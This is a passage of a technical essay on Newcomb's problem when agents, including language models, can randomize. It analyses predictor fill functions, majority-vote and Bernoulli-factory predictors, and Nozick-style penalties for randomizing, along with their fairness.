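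The method could help against a predictor that doesn't have the seed, but only if the string varies enough. Jang, Kim and Lee tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), mainly on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 200 calls per task at temperature 1. They asked it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B every time.

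| Request | Favourite answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of calls. A higher temperature doesn't solve this. Jang and colleagues found gaps of 14 or more between the two highest logits on some tasks. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would require a temperature near 17, but the service allows at most 2.

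The model could nevertheless state the distribution accurately. Jang and colleagues scored the answers by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. Plain requests for one sample scored 0.52 on average. Asking the model to follow a written-out sampling procedure reduced the distance only to 0.48, because the procedure begins with a random number that the model must supply. When they asked it to state the probabilities instead, the distance fell to 0.03.

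Training to follow instructions seems to make models worse at choosing randomly. In three families of open-weight models, the average distance was about 0.2 before this training and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 after it. Five other instruction-trained families also chose certain numbers disproportionately often. These tests didn't include the newest models, so it is uncertain whether they do better.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) includes an answer that shows two ways a written procedure can fail. The task was to produce a 1 with probability 0.75. The model proposed flipping three fair coins and answering 0 only if all came up heads, which would give a 1 with probability 0.875. It had no coins, so it assumed that they had landed tails, heads, tails.

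In principle, an agent can make a nearly fair coin out of a biased one by flipping it several times and checking whether the number of tails is even. If the coin lands heads 85% of the time, ten independent flips give an even number of tails with probability (1 + 0.7¹⁰)/2, or 51.4% (derivation). But the flips have to be independent, and flips that a model writes one after another in a single answer may not be.

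Outside sources of randomness avoid these problems. An agent with a code tool can call a random number generator, which makes its choice as random as the generator's output. The draw is private unless the developer controls the generator's seed. The agent can also use anything in its input that the predictor fails to copy, such as the time of day to the second. The developer can't inspect the model's intentions, but can apply a practical counterpart of Cooper and colleagues' check for private randomness by looking in the log for a call to a random number tool.

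### Which rules present systems can implement

A developer who has the weights can reproduce a single answer exactly from a shared seed by using batch-invariant routines, a seeded sampler, and the same hardware and software for both runs. If the agent uses tools, they must also return the same results in both runs. An outsider can come close with an open-weight model if the company that runs it discloses the seed and the sampling code. An outsider doesn't have the weights of a closed model, and Hydari and Iqbal note that companies that let users set a seed may promise only a best effort at repeating the output.

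In the standard Newcomb's problem, a developer can implement the shared-seed rule without replaying anything (derivation). The agent doesn't see inside the opaque box before it chooses, so the environment can let the agent choose first, then fill the box or leave it empty to match. The payoffs are the same as with a perfect prediction. The developer does need a replay if the prediction affects what the agent sees before choosing, as it would if both boxes were transparent.

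The rule that the predictor knows only the probabilities is easy to implement when the choice is the next token, because one pass through the model gives p, up to rounding. If the model reasons first, p is a sum over every text it might write before choosing. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of just 20 tokens. That is too many to sum over, so in practice the predictor must estimate p from repeated runs.

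A penalty on mixing is hard to apply literally. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model that samples from its full vocabulary at any temperature above zero mixes at least a little, and Nozick's rule would always leave the box empty. Many systems, however, discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Karvonen and colleagues' standard setting, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability. If the choice is a single token, a model that gives "one" a probability of 0.96 then has p = 1 and gets the million, while a model that gives it 0.94 still mixes and doesn't get the million (derivation).

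Even at temperature zero, a model on an ordinary server can give different answers to the same prompt, because other users' traffic affects its output. If "Queens, New York" and "New York City" had been the two choices in Newcomb's problem, anyone who tested the model 1,000 times would have measured p = 0.992 for the first, and a strict penalty on mixing would have cost the agent the million dollars.

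## Predictors that know only the action probabilities

A predictor that lacks the agent's seed may still know its policy exactly. It then has to decide from p alone whether to fill the opaque box, and the fill function f(p) gives the probability that it does. As derived earlier, the agent's expected payoff is

V(p) = f(p) × M + (1 − p) × K.

Lowering p by one percentage point earns the agent $10 through the second term, because it takes the transparent box more often. A drop in f of only a thousandth of a percentage point loses it $10 through the first term. Always one-boxing is therefore a best policy exactly when f(p) is at most f(1) − (1 − p)/1000 for every p (derivation). If a stochastic policy is best and f is smooth at that policy's p, the slope of f there must be K/M, or 0.001.

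### One simulation with a fresh seed

The simplest predictor of this kind simulates the agent once with a fresh seed instead of calculating p. This gives f(p) = p, so the average payoff is the same as with a shared seed, and the best policy is again p = 1.

A less accurate predictor can work in the same way. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes one that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills the box with probability 1/2. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. The fill function is f(p) = 1/4 + p/2, so one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. A predictor of this type with accuracy R has a linear fill function with slope 2R − 1. The slope exceeds 0.001 when R is above 0.5005, which is also the break-even point in Neal's calculation for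 players who don't randomize.

### A threshold

A predictor that knows p is most accurate if it always forecasts the more likely action, so it fills the box exactly when p is at least a threshold t, here 1/2. Below t, the box is empty and the agent gets at most $1,000. At or above t, the agent gets M + (1 − p)K on average, which falls as p rises. The best policy is therefore p = t, which is worth M + (1 − t)K (derivation), or $1,000,500 for t = 1/2 and $1,000,100 for t = 0.9.

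At p = 1/2, both forecasts are equally accurate, so a predictor designed only for accuracy could break the tie either way, but the choice greatly affects the agent's payoff. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when p exceeds 1/2. An agent with p = 0.51 gets $1,000,490 on average, and one with p = 0.501 gets $1,000,499. The agent can always improve on a value above 1/2 by moving halfway towards 1/2, but at 1/2 itself it gets only $500 on average. There is therefore no best policy, because the average payoff can get arbitrarily close to $1,000,500 without reaching it.

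### An early attempt to cheat

The forum post *Cheating Omega* proposes a way to exploit a predictor of this kind (such forums usually call the predictor Omega). The player plans to flip two quantum coins and take both boxes only if both land tails, so p = 3/4. Three of the four results pay $1,000,000 and the other pays $1,001,000, for an average of $1,000,250, which is $250 more than a plain one-boxer gets. A finer random source would let the player bring p close to 1/2 and the gain close to $500.

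The sums are right if Omega follows a threshold rule with t = 1/2. The post assumes that Omega has to set up the boxes in advance, cannot foresee the flips, and always predicts the more likely action. Newcomb's problem doesn't require a predictor to follow that rule. The post also states at the start that Omega has never been wrong, but this Omega would be wrong about this player a quarter of the time.

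The post then supposes that Omega reverses some of its predictions at random. If it reverses 1% of them, the two-flip player gets $990,250 on average, a one-boxer $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. If it reverses 49.9%, the figures are $501,250, $501,000 and $500,000. The two-flip player stays $250 ahead of the one-boxer because the fill function is flat above 1/2, so lowering p from 1 to a value still above 1/2 doesn't reduce the chance that the box is filled.

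From this the post concludes that quantum dice remove the dilemma from Newcomb's problem. Using the dice gains almost $500 over one-boxing, however good Omega is. If Omega tosses a coin, two-boxing gains $1,000 over one-boxing, with an average of $501,000, but the post wrongly gives this gain as almost $500 too. Two-boxing is therefore still better than the dice if the predictor is bad enough, which means that Omega is right about players who don't randomize with a probability below 0.50025 (derivation).

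Several commenters on the post proposed other fill functions. One pointed to Nozick's note about players who randomize. Another suggested that Omega leave the box empty unless the player one-boxes with probability 1. When somebody objected that a player might die before choosing, the threshold was changed to "greater than 99.95%", which limits the player's gain from randomizing to less than 50 cents. Another proposal was that Omega remove money from the box in proportion to the probability of two-boxing. The player then gets pM for certain from that box, and the average is the same as with one fresh-seed simulation. The post's writer objected that Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty, but Omega can follow that rule and keep the same average by filling the box with probability p.

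Another reply had Omega fill the box 75% of the time for a player who one-boxes 75% of the time, and concluded that the player should one-box half the time for an expected $250,000. This is a mistake. Under f(p) = p, one-boxing half the time is worth $500,500, and one-boxing always is worth $1,000,000. (The figure of $250,000 is M × p(1 − p) at p = 1/2, so perhaps the reply counted only the cases where the box is full and the player takes both.)

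The longest dispute was with a reader who insisted that a predictor that can't predict dice isn't Omega. The reader was in effect assuming the shared-seed rule, under which the trick fails, while the post used a threshold, so the disagreement was more about the rules of the problem than about the best strategy.

One reader doubted whether a player can choose between an 80% and a 90% chance of one-boxing, since a player who might adopt either already has some overall probability between the two. This raises the question of when the predictor reads p, which matters under a threshold rule. Suppose an agent tosses a private fair coin at breakfast to decide whether to become a firm one-boxer or a firm two-boxer, and chooses its boxes at noon. A predictor that reads the policy before breakfast finds p = 1/2 and fills the box, so the agent averages $1,000,500. A predictor that reads it at eleven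 finds either 1 or 0, and the agent averages $500,500 (derivation). With f(p) = p, the average is the same at both times because f is linear. A language model that reasons before answering is in a similar position, since its probability of writing "one" may be 1/2 before it reasons and close to 0 or 1 afterward.

### Majority votes

A predictor that cannot read p can estimate it from several runs with fresh seeds. Suppose it runs three copies and fills the box if at least two of them one-box. Then

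f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The slope is 6p(1 − p), which equals 0.001 at p = 0.99983 (derivation). An agent with this policy two-boxes about once in 6,000 times, so it earns almost 17 cents on average from the transparent box. The chance that two of the three copies two-box is about one in 12 million, which costs the agent 8 cents on average. It therefore earns about 8 cents more than it would by always one-boxing.

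With 101 copies, the slope is 101 × C(100, 50) × [p(1 − p)]⁵⁰. Here C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 things out of 100, about 1.009 × 10²⁹. Setting the slope equal to 0.001 gives p(1 − p) = 0.2089 and p = 0.703. The agent earns $297 on average from the transparent box, but the small chance that the vote goes against it reduces its expected earnings by about $10. The table gives the best policy for votes of several sizes (derivation).

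| Copies the predictor runs | Agent's best p | Average gain over $1,000,000 | Predictor's accuracy at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $0.08 | 99.98% |
| 11 | 0.946 | $45 | 94.6% |
| 101 | 0.703 | $287 | 70.3% |
| 1,001 | 0.571 | $426 | 57.1% |
| Exact threshold at 1/2 | 0.5 | $500 | 50% |

With a single copy, any increase in the agent's chance of two-boxing lowers the chance of a full box by the same amount, so the agent loses about a thousand times what it gains. In a majority vote, a single dissenting copy doesn't change the result. When p, the probability of one-boxing, is high, a majority of the copies is much less likely to two-box than the agent itself is, so the agent can gain by two-boxing occasionally. More copies make the vote more reliable, so p can move closer to 1/2 before the risk of an empty box outweighs the extra money.

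More simulations thus give the predictor a better estimate of p but worse forecasts of what the agent will do, provided the agent has adapted to the rule. The effect of raising the threshold t also depends on whether the agent adapts. *Cheating Omega* asks whether Omega should lean towards two-box predictions to punish players who randomize, even if this makes it less accurate. If Omega raises t from 0.5 to 0.9, its accuracy in predicting a player who stays at p = 0.75 falls from 75% to 25%. But a player who knows the threshold will move from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, which raises Omega's accuracy from 50% to 90%.

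To get the agent to one-box every time, a predictor can require all its copies of the agent to one-box. With n copies, f(p) = pⁿ, which is at most p, so p = 1 is the best policy for any n (derivation).

### An agent that might be one of the copies

Neal argues that a causal decision theorist should one-box if she might be the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues study how far this idea extends. If there is one simulation and she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

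For the 75% accurate predictor, the credences are open to dispute. On heads there is only the real agent, and on tails there is also a copy. Halfing keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the copy. Thirding weights each position by the expected number of agents in it, so the three positions (real agent on heads, real agent on tails, copy on tails) are equally likely and the chance of being the copy is 1/3. Causal decision theory recommends one-boxing either way, by $249,250 under halfing and $332,667 under thirding (derivation).

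Cooper and colleagues adopt thirding because of a theorem that Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997. The theorem covers problems in which everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. In these problems, if the agent uses thirding, every policy that is optimal in advance is also ratifiable. This means that every action that has positive probability under the policy is causally best for an agent that expects to follow that policy.

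The three-copy vote is a good example (derivation). There are three copies and one real agent, so the agent has credence 3/4 in being a copy. If it is a copy, one-boxing makes a difference only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and it is then worth M. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs K. The two considerations balance when

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × M = 1/4 × K.

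This simplifies to 6p(1 − p) = K/M, the same condition that the best policy must satisfy. It has two solutions, p = 0.99983, which is the best policy, and p = 0.00017, which is the worst. Always two-boxing (p = 0), worth $1,000, is also ratifiable, because an agent that expects every other copy to two-box cannot swing the vote alone. So the theorem guarantees that the best policy is ratifiable, but not that the agent will arrive at it.

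The main example of Cooper and colleagues is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must choose whether to cooperate by keeping silent or to defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that prevents new memories, and has to choose on two separate awakenings. Dorothea gets 3 points if Theodora cooperates both times, and 2 points more if she herself defects. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, then on each awakening Theodora cooperates with probability

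F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), where 3p² − 2p³ is the probability that the three-copy vote favours cooperation. Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her on each awakening, then doing what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives her credence 6/7 that she is simulated. The ratifiable policies are p = 0, p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. Of these, 0.88 is optimal and 0.36 is the worst possible policy. Dorothea's average score is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p), which is 2.19 at the optimum and 2.08 if she always cooperates or always defects (derivation).

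### Which fill functions can runs produce?

Dorothea's example works because F happens to be something that three simulations and a biased coin can reproduce. In general, a predictor that runs the agent N times with fresh seeds sees some number k of one-boxing copies, and the order in which they appear tells it nothing more about p. It can fill the box with a probability g(k) that it is free to choose, but that must lie between 0 and 1. Its fill function is therefore

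f(p) = Σ C(N, k) × g(k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N copies. Cooper and colleagues prove that N runs can produce a fill function exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most N, and both f and 1 − f can be written in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. The three-copy vote meets the condition although 3p² − 2p³ has a minus sign, because the same function is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

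The test is easier if the number of runs is not limited in advance. With two actions, a polynomial qualifies if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, or is constantly 0 or constantly 1. Cooper and colleagues give 4p(1 − p) as a polynomial that fails. A predictor with this fill function would always fill the box at p = 1/2 and never at p = 0. At p = 0 every copy two-boxes, so the predictor must leave the box empty whenever it sees N two-boxing copies. At p = 1/2 it sees this with probability 1/2ᴺ, so it sometimes leaves the box empty when it should fill it.

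If the peak is lowered slightly, a predictor can achieve the function, but only with many runs. For the fill function 0.99 × 4p(1 − p), which means filling the box 99% of the time at p = 1/2, the formula gives g(k) = 3.96 × k(N − k)/(N(N − 1)). The smallest N for which this never exceeds 1 is 99 (derivation), so the predictor needs at least 99 runs.

Many natural functions aren't polynomials. In a second version of the twins' story, f(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which the predictor can't reproduce exactly with any fixed number of runs. It can approximate such a function by running the agent N times, taking the share of copies that one-boxed (or, for the twins, cooperated) as its estimate of p, and applying f to the estimate. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any continuous f, meaning one without jumps, the largest error over all p shrinks to zero as N grows. They also prove that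 the policies optimal against the approximations approach those optimal against f itself.

The approximation has to be very good to be useful in Newcomb's problem, because an error of 0.001 in the probability of filling the opaque box changes the expected payoff by $1,000, the amount in the transparent box. If p is near 1/2, the predictor needs 250,000 runs to estimate it with a standard error of 0.001 (derivation).

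### Why a threshold is out of reach

A threshold rule has a jump at t, which no number of runs can reproduce. Polynomials are continuous, and so is any uniform limit of continuous functions. Any fill function the runs produce will therefore be wrong by 1/2, or nearly so, for some policy at or just below t.

An agent that aims exactly at the threshold, with p = 1/2, wins the majority vote half the time for any odd number of copies. It therefore averages $500,500 rather than the $1,000,500 it would get if the threshold were applied exactly. An agent with p = 0.51 earns $490 on average from the transparent box, so it comes out ahead of a plain one-boxer only if it loses the vote less than 0.049% of the time, which requires about 27,000 copies (derivation).

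Because of jumps, beliefs about being simulated also cannot always justify optimal policies. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent receives a bottle of wine. A demon poisoned the wine the day before if it predicted that the agent would drink with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1, abstaining 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be good, so drinking looks better than abstaining. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem arises under every theory of where the agent might be located that meets two reasonable conditions. The theory must give positive credence to being any exact copy that might exist (and treat that copy's action as the agent's own), and it must give no credence to situations that cannot occur.

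A demon that only runs the agent cannot carry out this rule either. Suppose it runs N copies and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The agent's best policy is to drink with probability about 1/(202N) (derivation). With 100 copies, the agent drinks about once in 20,000 times and does slightly better on average than one that never drinks.

### Predictors that may run the agent as often as they like

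So far the number of runs was fixed in advance. A predictor could instead decide after each run whether to run the agent again, and it could also toss coins of its own. This is the Bernoulli factory problem. We have a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, and we can toss it as often as we like. For a given function f, we must produce one toss of a new coin that lands heads with probability exactly f(p). Here, each run of the agent is a toss of the original coin, and the decision to fill the box is the toss of the new coin.

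Mossel and Peres's *New coins from old* gives some simple examples. One makes a fair coin from a biased one by tossing it twice, counting head–tail as heads and tail–head as tails, and starting again if the two tosses agree, a trick von Neumann published in 1951. Another turns a coin with heads probability p into one with heads probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) by tossing twice, starting again if the tosses differ, and otherwise reporting the shared result. This second function isn't a polynomial, so a predictor cannot produce it with a fixed number of runs, although it needs at most four on average for any p. Against a predictor that uses this function, the agent's best policy is p ≈ 0.9995, which gains about 25 cents (derivation).

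Mossel and Peres also show that a predictor with a finite number of internal states can produce exactly those functions of p that are ratios of polynomials with rational coefficients and stay strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The square root of p isn't such a ratio, but a predictor that also has a stack, a simple kind of unlimited memory, can produce it.

Keane and O'Brien settled in 1994 what is possible without any limit on memory. Paes Leme and Schneider (2022), in *Multiparameter Bernoulli Factories*, restate the theorem for p anywhere from 0 to 1, including the endpoints. A factory for f exists exactly when f is continuous and is either constantly 0, constantly 1, or satisfies

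min(p, 1 − p)ᵐ ≤ f(p) ≤ 1 − min(p, 1 − p)ᵐ

for some whole number m and every p. The inequality prevents f from touching 0 or 1 at any p strictly between 0 and 1, and from approaching them too quickly near the ends.

Continuity is necessary because the predictor sees only the agent's choices, and two agents with nearly equal p produce each sequence of choices with nearly the same probability. The inequality is necessary for a similar reason. Suppose that for some p strictly between 0 and 1, the predictor leaves the box empty with positive probability. Then it does so after some finite record of runs, such as one box, both, both. An agent with any other p strictly between 0 and 1 also produces that record with positive probability, so the predictor sometimes leaves the box empty for that agent too. Therefore, if the predictor is certain to fill the box at p = 1/2, it is certain to fill it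 at every p strictly between 0 and 1.

This also excludes some continuous functions. One is the fill function min(2p, 1), which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1/2 and then stays at 1. The agent's best policy against it is p = 1/2, worth $1,000,500, just as with the threshold (derivation). But no predictor can produce this function by running the agent, because it equals 1 at every p from 1/2 up. A predictor can approximate the function arbitrarily closely, since it is continuous, but the agent will then never be quite certain of getting the million at p = 1/2.

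Łatuszyński, Kosmidis and colleagues (2009) prove in *Simulating Events of Unknown Probabilities via Reverse Time Martingales* that no factory can double p, even if p is guaranteed to be below 1/2. At p = 1/4 the predictor has to leave the box empty half the time, so for some number T, it has a positive probability of deciding to do so within T runs. As p rises from 1/4 towards 1/2, the probability of any set of records of length T falls by a factor of at most 2ᵀ, so the probability of an empty box stays above some fixed positive number. But the required probability, 1 − 2p, goes to zero, so the predictor leaves the box empty too often when p is close enough to 1/2.

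The predictor can avoid the problem by keeping the probability of filling the box below 1. For small positive ε, an algorithm by Nacu and Peres lets it fill the box with probability min(2p, 1 − 2ε). Łatuszyński and colleagues report that for ε = 0.1, which caps the probability at 80%, the bounds the algorithm relies on hold only from 32,768 runs upwards, and that this number grows as ε shrinks. A straightforward implementation also has to handle astronomically large sets of possible records, which their own version avoids.

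### Reading the probabilities instead

An exact threshold therefore requires a predictor that reads p from the program. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this is natural for a predictor with the agent's source code, since it could work through the program once and compute the probability of each action. For such cases, they considered applying the dependence function directly to the agent's action, without simulated draws, but found that the resulting beliefs don't support the optimal policy.

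A threshold rule also requires an exact reading of p. If the predictor's reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, an agent that sets p at a threshold of 1/2 will be read as below it half the time. The agent does best with a margin of about 4.6 standard deviations, which puts p at 0.546 and its average payoff at about $1,000,452 (derivation). It would do about equally well against a predictor that takes a majority vote of 2,500 copies of the agent, because the share of one-boxers among that many copies has almost the same error.

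A predictor can read p directly from a language model whose choice is its next token, but must estimate p from repeated runs if the model reasons first. A probability read at the end of one simulated chain of reasoning is also only an estimate, because the real agent may reason differently. An agent that reasons therefore faces a smooth fill function, even if the developer wrote a threshold into the rules.

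## Penalties for randomizing

Under a threshold rule, an agent can profit by occasionally two-boxing. Nozick's 1969 note removes this profit by leaving the opaque box empty if the predictor foresees that the player will "consciously randomize". Nozick's examples are flipping a coin and letting the colour of the next object the player happens to see decide. Gardner's 1974 column drops the word "consciously" and applies the rule to players who will base the choice "on some random event".

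### The cost of a small deviation

Suppose the predictor knows p and counts every p strictly between 0 and 1 as randomizing. A player with p = 0 also finds the opaque box empty, because the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The average payoffs are therefore (derivation)

V(1) = M, and V(p) = (1 − p)K for every p below 1.

The best policy is to always one-box (p = 1), which pays $1,000,000. Among all other policies, the average payoff falls as p rises, from $1,000 for always two-boxing to $500 for flipping a fair coin and $1 for one-boxing 999 times in 1,000. The policies closest to the best one therefore have the lowest payoffs, which is a problem for a learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps.

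The penalty is also a problem for an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose the agent does the opposite of what it intends with probability 0.001. If it intends to one-box, p is 0.999 and it averages $1. If it intends to two-box, p is 0.001 and it averages $999. The agent should therefore intend to two-box (derivation). Against a predictor that simulates it once with a fresh seed, however, it would average $999,001 by intending to one-box and $1,999 by intending to two-box.

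Every physical agent makes some mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), use the example of a cosmic ray that very occasionally makes an agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would. If the predictor counts such accidents as randomizing, no physical agent has p exactly equal to 1, so none gets the million.

The obvious fix is to allow a tolerance e, so that the predictor fills the box when p is at least 1 − e. This is a threshold rule with t = 1 − e, so the best policy is p = 1 − e, worth M + eK. A tolerance of 1% lets the agent gain $10 by randomizing. To protect agents that slip, the designer has to set e at or above their error rate, and an agent that slips less often can use the rest of the tolerance to two-box on purpose. This tradeoff is worthwhile in Newcomb's problem, because the designer gives away at most eK and an honest agent that sometimes slips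 still gets about a million dollars.

### What counts as randomizing

The calculation above assumed that the predictor looks at p, but Nozick's wording is about how the player decides. A penalty could apply to at least three different things:

- A penalty on consulting a coin applies if the player deliberately lets a coin, or something used like one, settle the choice.
- A penalty on action probabilities applies if the policy has p strictly between 0 and 1.
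- A penalty on unpredictability applies if the predictor, using everything it knows, still cannot be sure of the choice.

For a player who tosses a private fair coin, all three agree. They disagree about other players.

| Player | Consulting a coin | Action probabilities | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is undecided, but her reasoning will lead her to one box | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty only if the predictor can't follow her reasoning |
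| Uses a pseudo-random rule that the predictor can compute | Penalty | Depends on whether the seed is part of the policy | No penalty |
| Intends to one-box but sometimes slips | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty unless the predictor can foresee the slips |

Some undecided readers wrote to Gardner that they would try their best to settle on one box while the predictor could still take account of it, but hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they gave the predictor too little credit. Such a player may not know what she will finally do, but she isn't tossing a coin. If her thinking is deterministic, p is already 0 or 1. A penalty on unpredictability would affect her only if the predictor couldn't work out the result, in which case she would be penalized for the predictor's weakness.

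In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of *Death in Damascus*, the traveller can choose a city using either a pseudo-random source, which Death can predict, or a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. A penalty for consulting a coin applies to both methods, while a penalty for being unpredictable applies only to the truly random coin. The player in Leslie (1991) has faced the two boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as he could, and the predictor has foreseen every choice. Under Nozick's 1969 rule, this player would have found the opaque box empty whenever the predictor foresaw that he would try to randomize, even if he then took only that box.

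The designer of a penalty on action probabilities has to specify whether the seed is part of the policy. A program that simulates a fair coin has p = 1/2 when averaged over seeds, but if its seed is fixed, it has p = 0 or p = 1 and the penalty doesn't apply.

The 1969 wording exempts a player who slips, since she doesn't consciously randomize. The 1974 wording probably exempts her too, because she doesn't base her choice on the accident. Under a penalty on action probabilities, she loses the million unless the penalty includes a tolerance.

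Nozick's wording suits people better than programs. A person who tosses a coin first decides to toss it. A language model with a temperature above zero draws every token at random, whether or not its text is about randomizing, so it may never make a decision to randomize that the predictor could foresee.

### The fairness objection

According to the wiki entry *Newcomb's Problem*, which attributes the rule to Newcomb himself, leaving the box empty for coin-flippers "violates algorithm-independence". Algorithm-independence means that agents who make the same choices get the same payoffs, whatever algorithm produced the choices. The full objection has three premises:

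1. In a fair decision problem, an agent's payoff depends on what it does or would do, not on the procedure by which it decides.
2. Under Nozick's rule, the payoff depends on the procedure.
3. Payoffs in an unfair problem don't show which agents decide well.

If all three are true, Newcomb's problem with Nozick's rule is a poor test of a decision theory. The entry proposes to fix this with a form of shared seed, which would raise a coin-tosser's average payoff from $500 to $500,500.

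Yudkowsky's definition in *Fair problem class*, a page on Arbital (a former website that explained technical subjects), supports the first premise. In a fair class of problems, payoffs depend only on agents' "choices and policies". His example of an unfair problem pays an agent that chooses X over Y $10 if it chose X because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing if it chose X for any other reason, such as wanting the money.

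*Functional Decision Theory* supports the third premise. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in the predictor's forecast. They grant that their theory loses if a mind reader pays $1,000,000 only to followers of evidential decision theory, but such a loss is weak evidence of which theory makes better decisions. They claim only that their theory seems to do best in problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair by that standard, because the predictor responds to one-boxing however the player arrives at it, "so long as you one-box predictably".

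They also admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent that follows functional decision theory, and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The payoff depends only on the action, yet Fiona is always punished and other agents may not be. (If Fiona could randomize privately between two actions, and the copy drew its own random numbers, she would escape half the time.) The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that saying a theory does best in fair problems is a weak argument unless one defines that class and explains why it matters.

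This criticism damages a claim about all fair problems, but the objection to Nozick's rule depends only on the judgement that two players who both take one box should get the same payoff, even if one decided by reflection and the other by tossing a coin.

The second premise is easier to attack, because tossing a coin is itself something a person does. Nozick's rule could describe a problem with three options, in which the player can take one box, take both, or toss a coin and obey it. The third option is worth $500 on average, and every player can avoid it, whatever decision theory she follows. This is very different from punishing people for being evidential decision theorists. I see no clear unfairness in the rule for human players.

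The reply is less convincing for a program that draws its actions from a sampler, because the program doesn't toss a coin as a separate step. Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's critique, asks that anyone who states a decision problem specify clearly how agents are put into it. A penalty for consulting a coin doesn't easily meet this demand when the agents are programs, because the designer would have to say which of a program's many operations count as consulting a coin.

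### Action probabilities as behaviour

A designer can avoid that difficulty by penalizing p itself. The designer can answer the fairness objection by arguing that action probabilities are behaviour, since a penalty on p treats two programs with the same p alike even if their code is different. Yudkowsky's definition in *Fair problem class* explicitly allows this, because it lets payoffs depend on policies as well as choices.

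The threshold rule and Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, in which the box is full with probability p, both depend on p, so someone who accepts them as fair can't reject a penalty merely because it depends on p. Defining behaviour as the action the agent takes on this one occasion, which is either one-boxing or two-boxing and never a probability, would exclude the penalty, but it would also exclude those two problems.

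The reply holds for every penalty that depends only on p, whether strict, tolerant or graded, but not for a penalty on using a random source. Like Cooper and colleagues' check for private randomness, such a penalty can catch a program that reads a random number and then ignores it.

Penalties on unpredictability are a mixed case. Suppose two programs both have p = 1/2, but one draws from a seed that the predictor has and the other from hardware noise. Only the second is unpredictable, so it alone is penalized, even though both have the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that the player one-box "predictably" seems to allow this difference in treatment, but the definition in terms of choices and policies does not.

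### Detecting a mixture from samples

A predictor that can read p can apply a strict penalty directly, but one that can only run copies of the agent with fresh seeds has to look for disagreement among them. If the copies all receive the same input and one two-boxes while another one-boxes, the agent is mixing, but it may still be mixing even if they all one-box.

Suppose n copies all one-box. An agent with probability p produces this result with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately

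p = 1 − 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 unanimous runs, p could still be as low as 0.97. Even the 200 identical answers that Jang and colleagues got from GPT-4o are compatible with a probability as low as 0.985 for that answer. To have a 95% chance of catching an agent that two-boxes once in 1,000 times, the predictor needs 2,995 runs (derivation).

No number of copies can reproduce the strict penalty's jump at p = 1, but the predictor can make p = 1 the best policy by requiring all n copies to one-box, as in the previous section. Under that rule, a given error rate loses the agent more money as n grows. An agent that intends to one-box but slips once in 1,000 times gets the million 90.5% of the time with 100 copies and only 5% of the time with 3,000. With 6,907 or more copies, it does better by intending to two-box (derivation).

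Allowing one dissenting copy out of 100 greatly raises the same agent's chance of getting the million, to 99.5%. This makes deliberate mixing profitable again, but the best policy two-boxes only about once in ten million times and gains less than a hundredth of a cent (derivation).

### Graded penalties

A penalty can also grow with the amount of mixing. One natural choice is a fine of c × p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2. The predictor can impose this fine on average by simulating two copies of the agent with fresh seeds and charging the agent c/2 if they disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

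If the predictor otherwise fills the box with probability p, the fine doesn't change the best policy, which is p = 1 already. It matters more under a threshold rule. For p at or above the threshold t, the agent's average payoff becomes

V(p) = M + (1 − p)K − c × p(1 − p).

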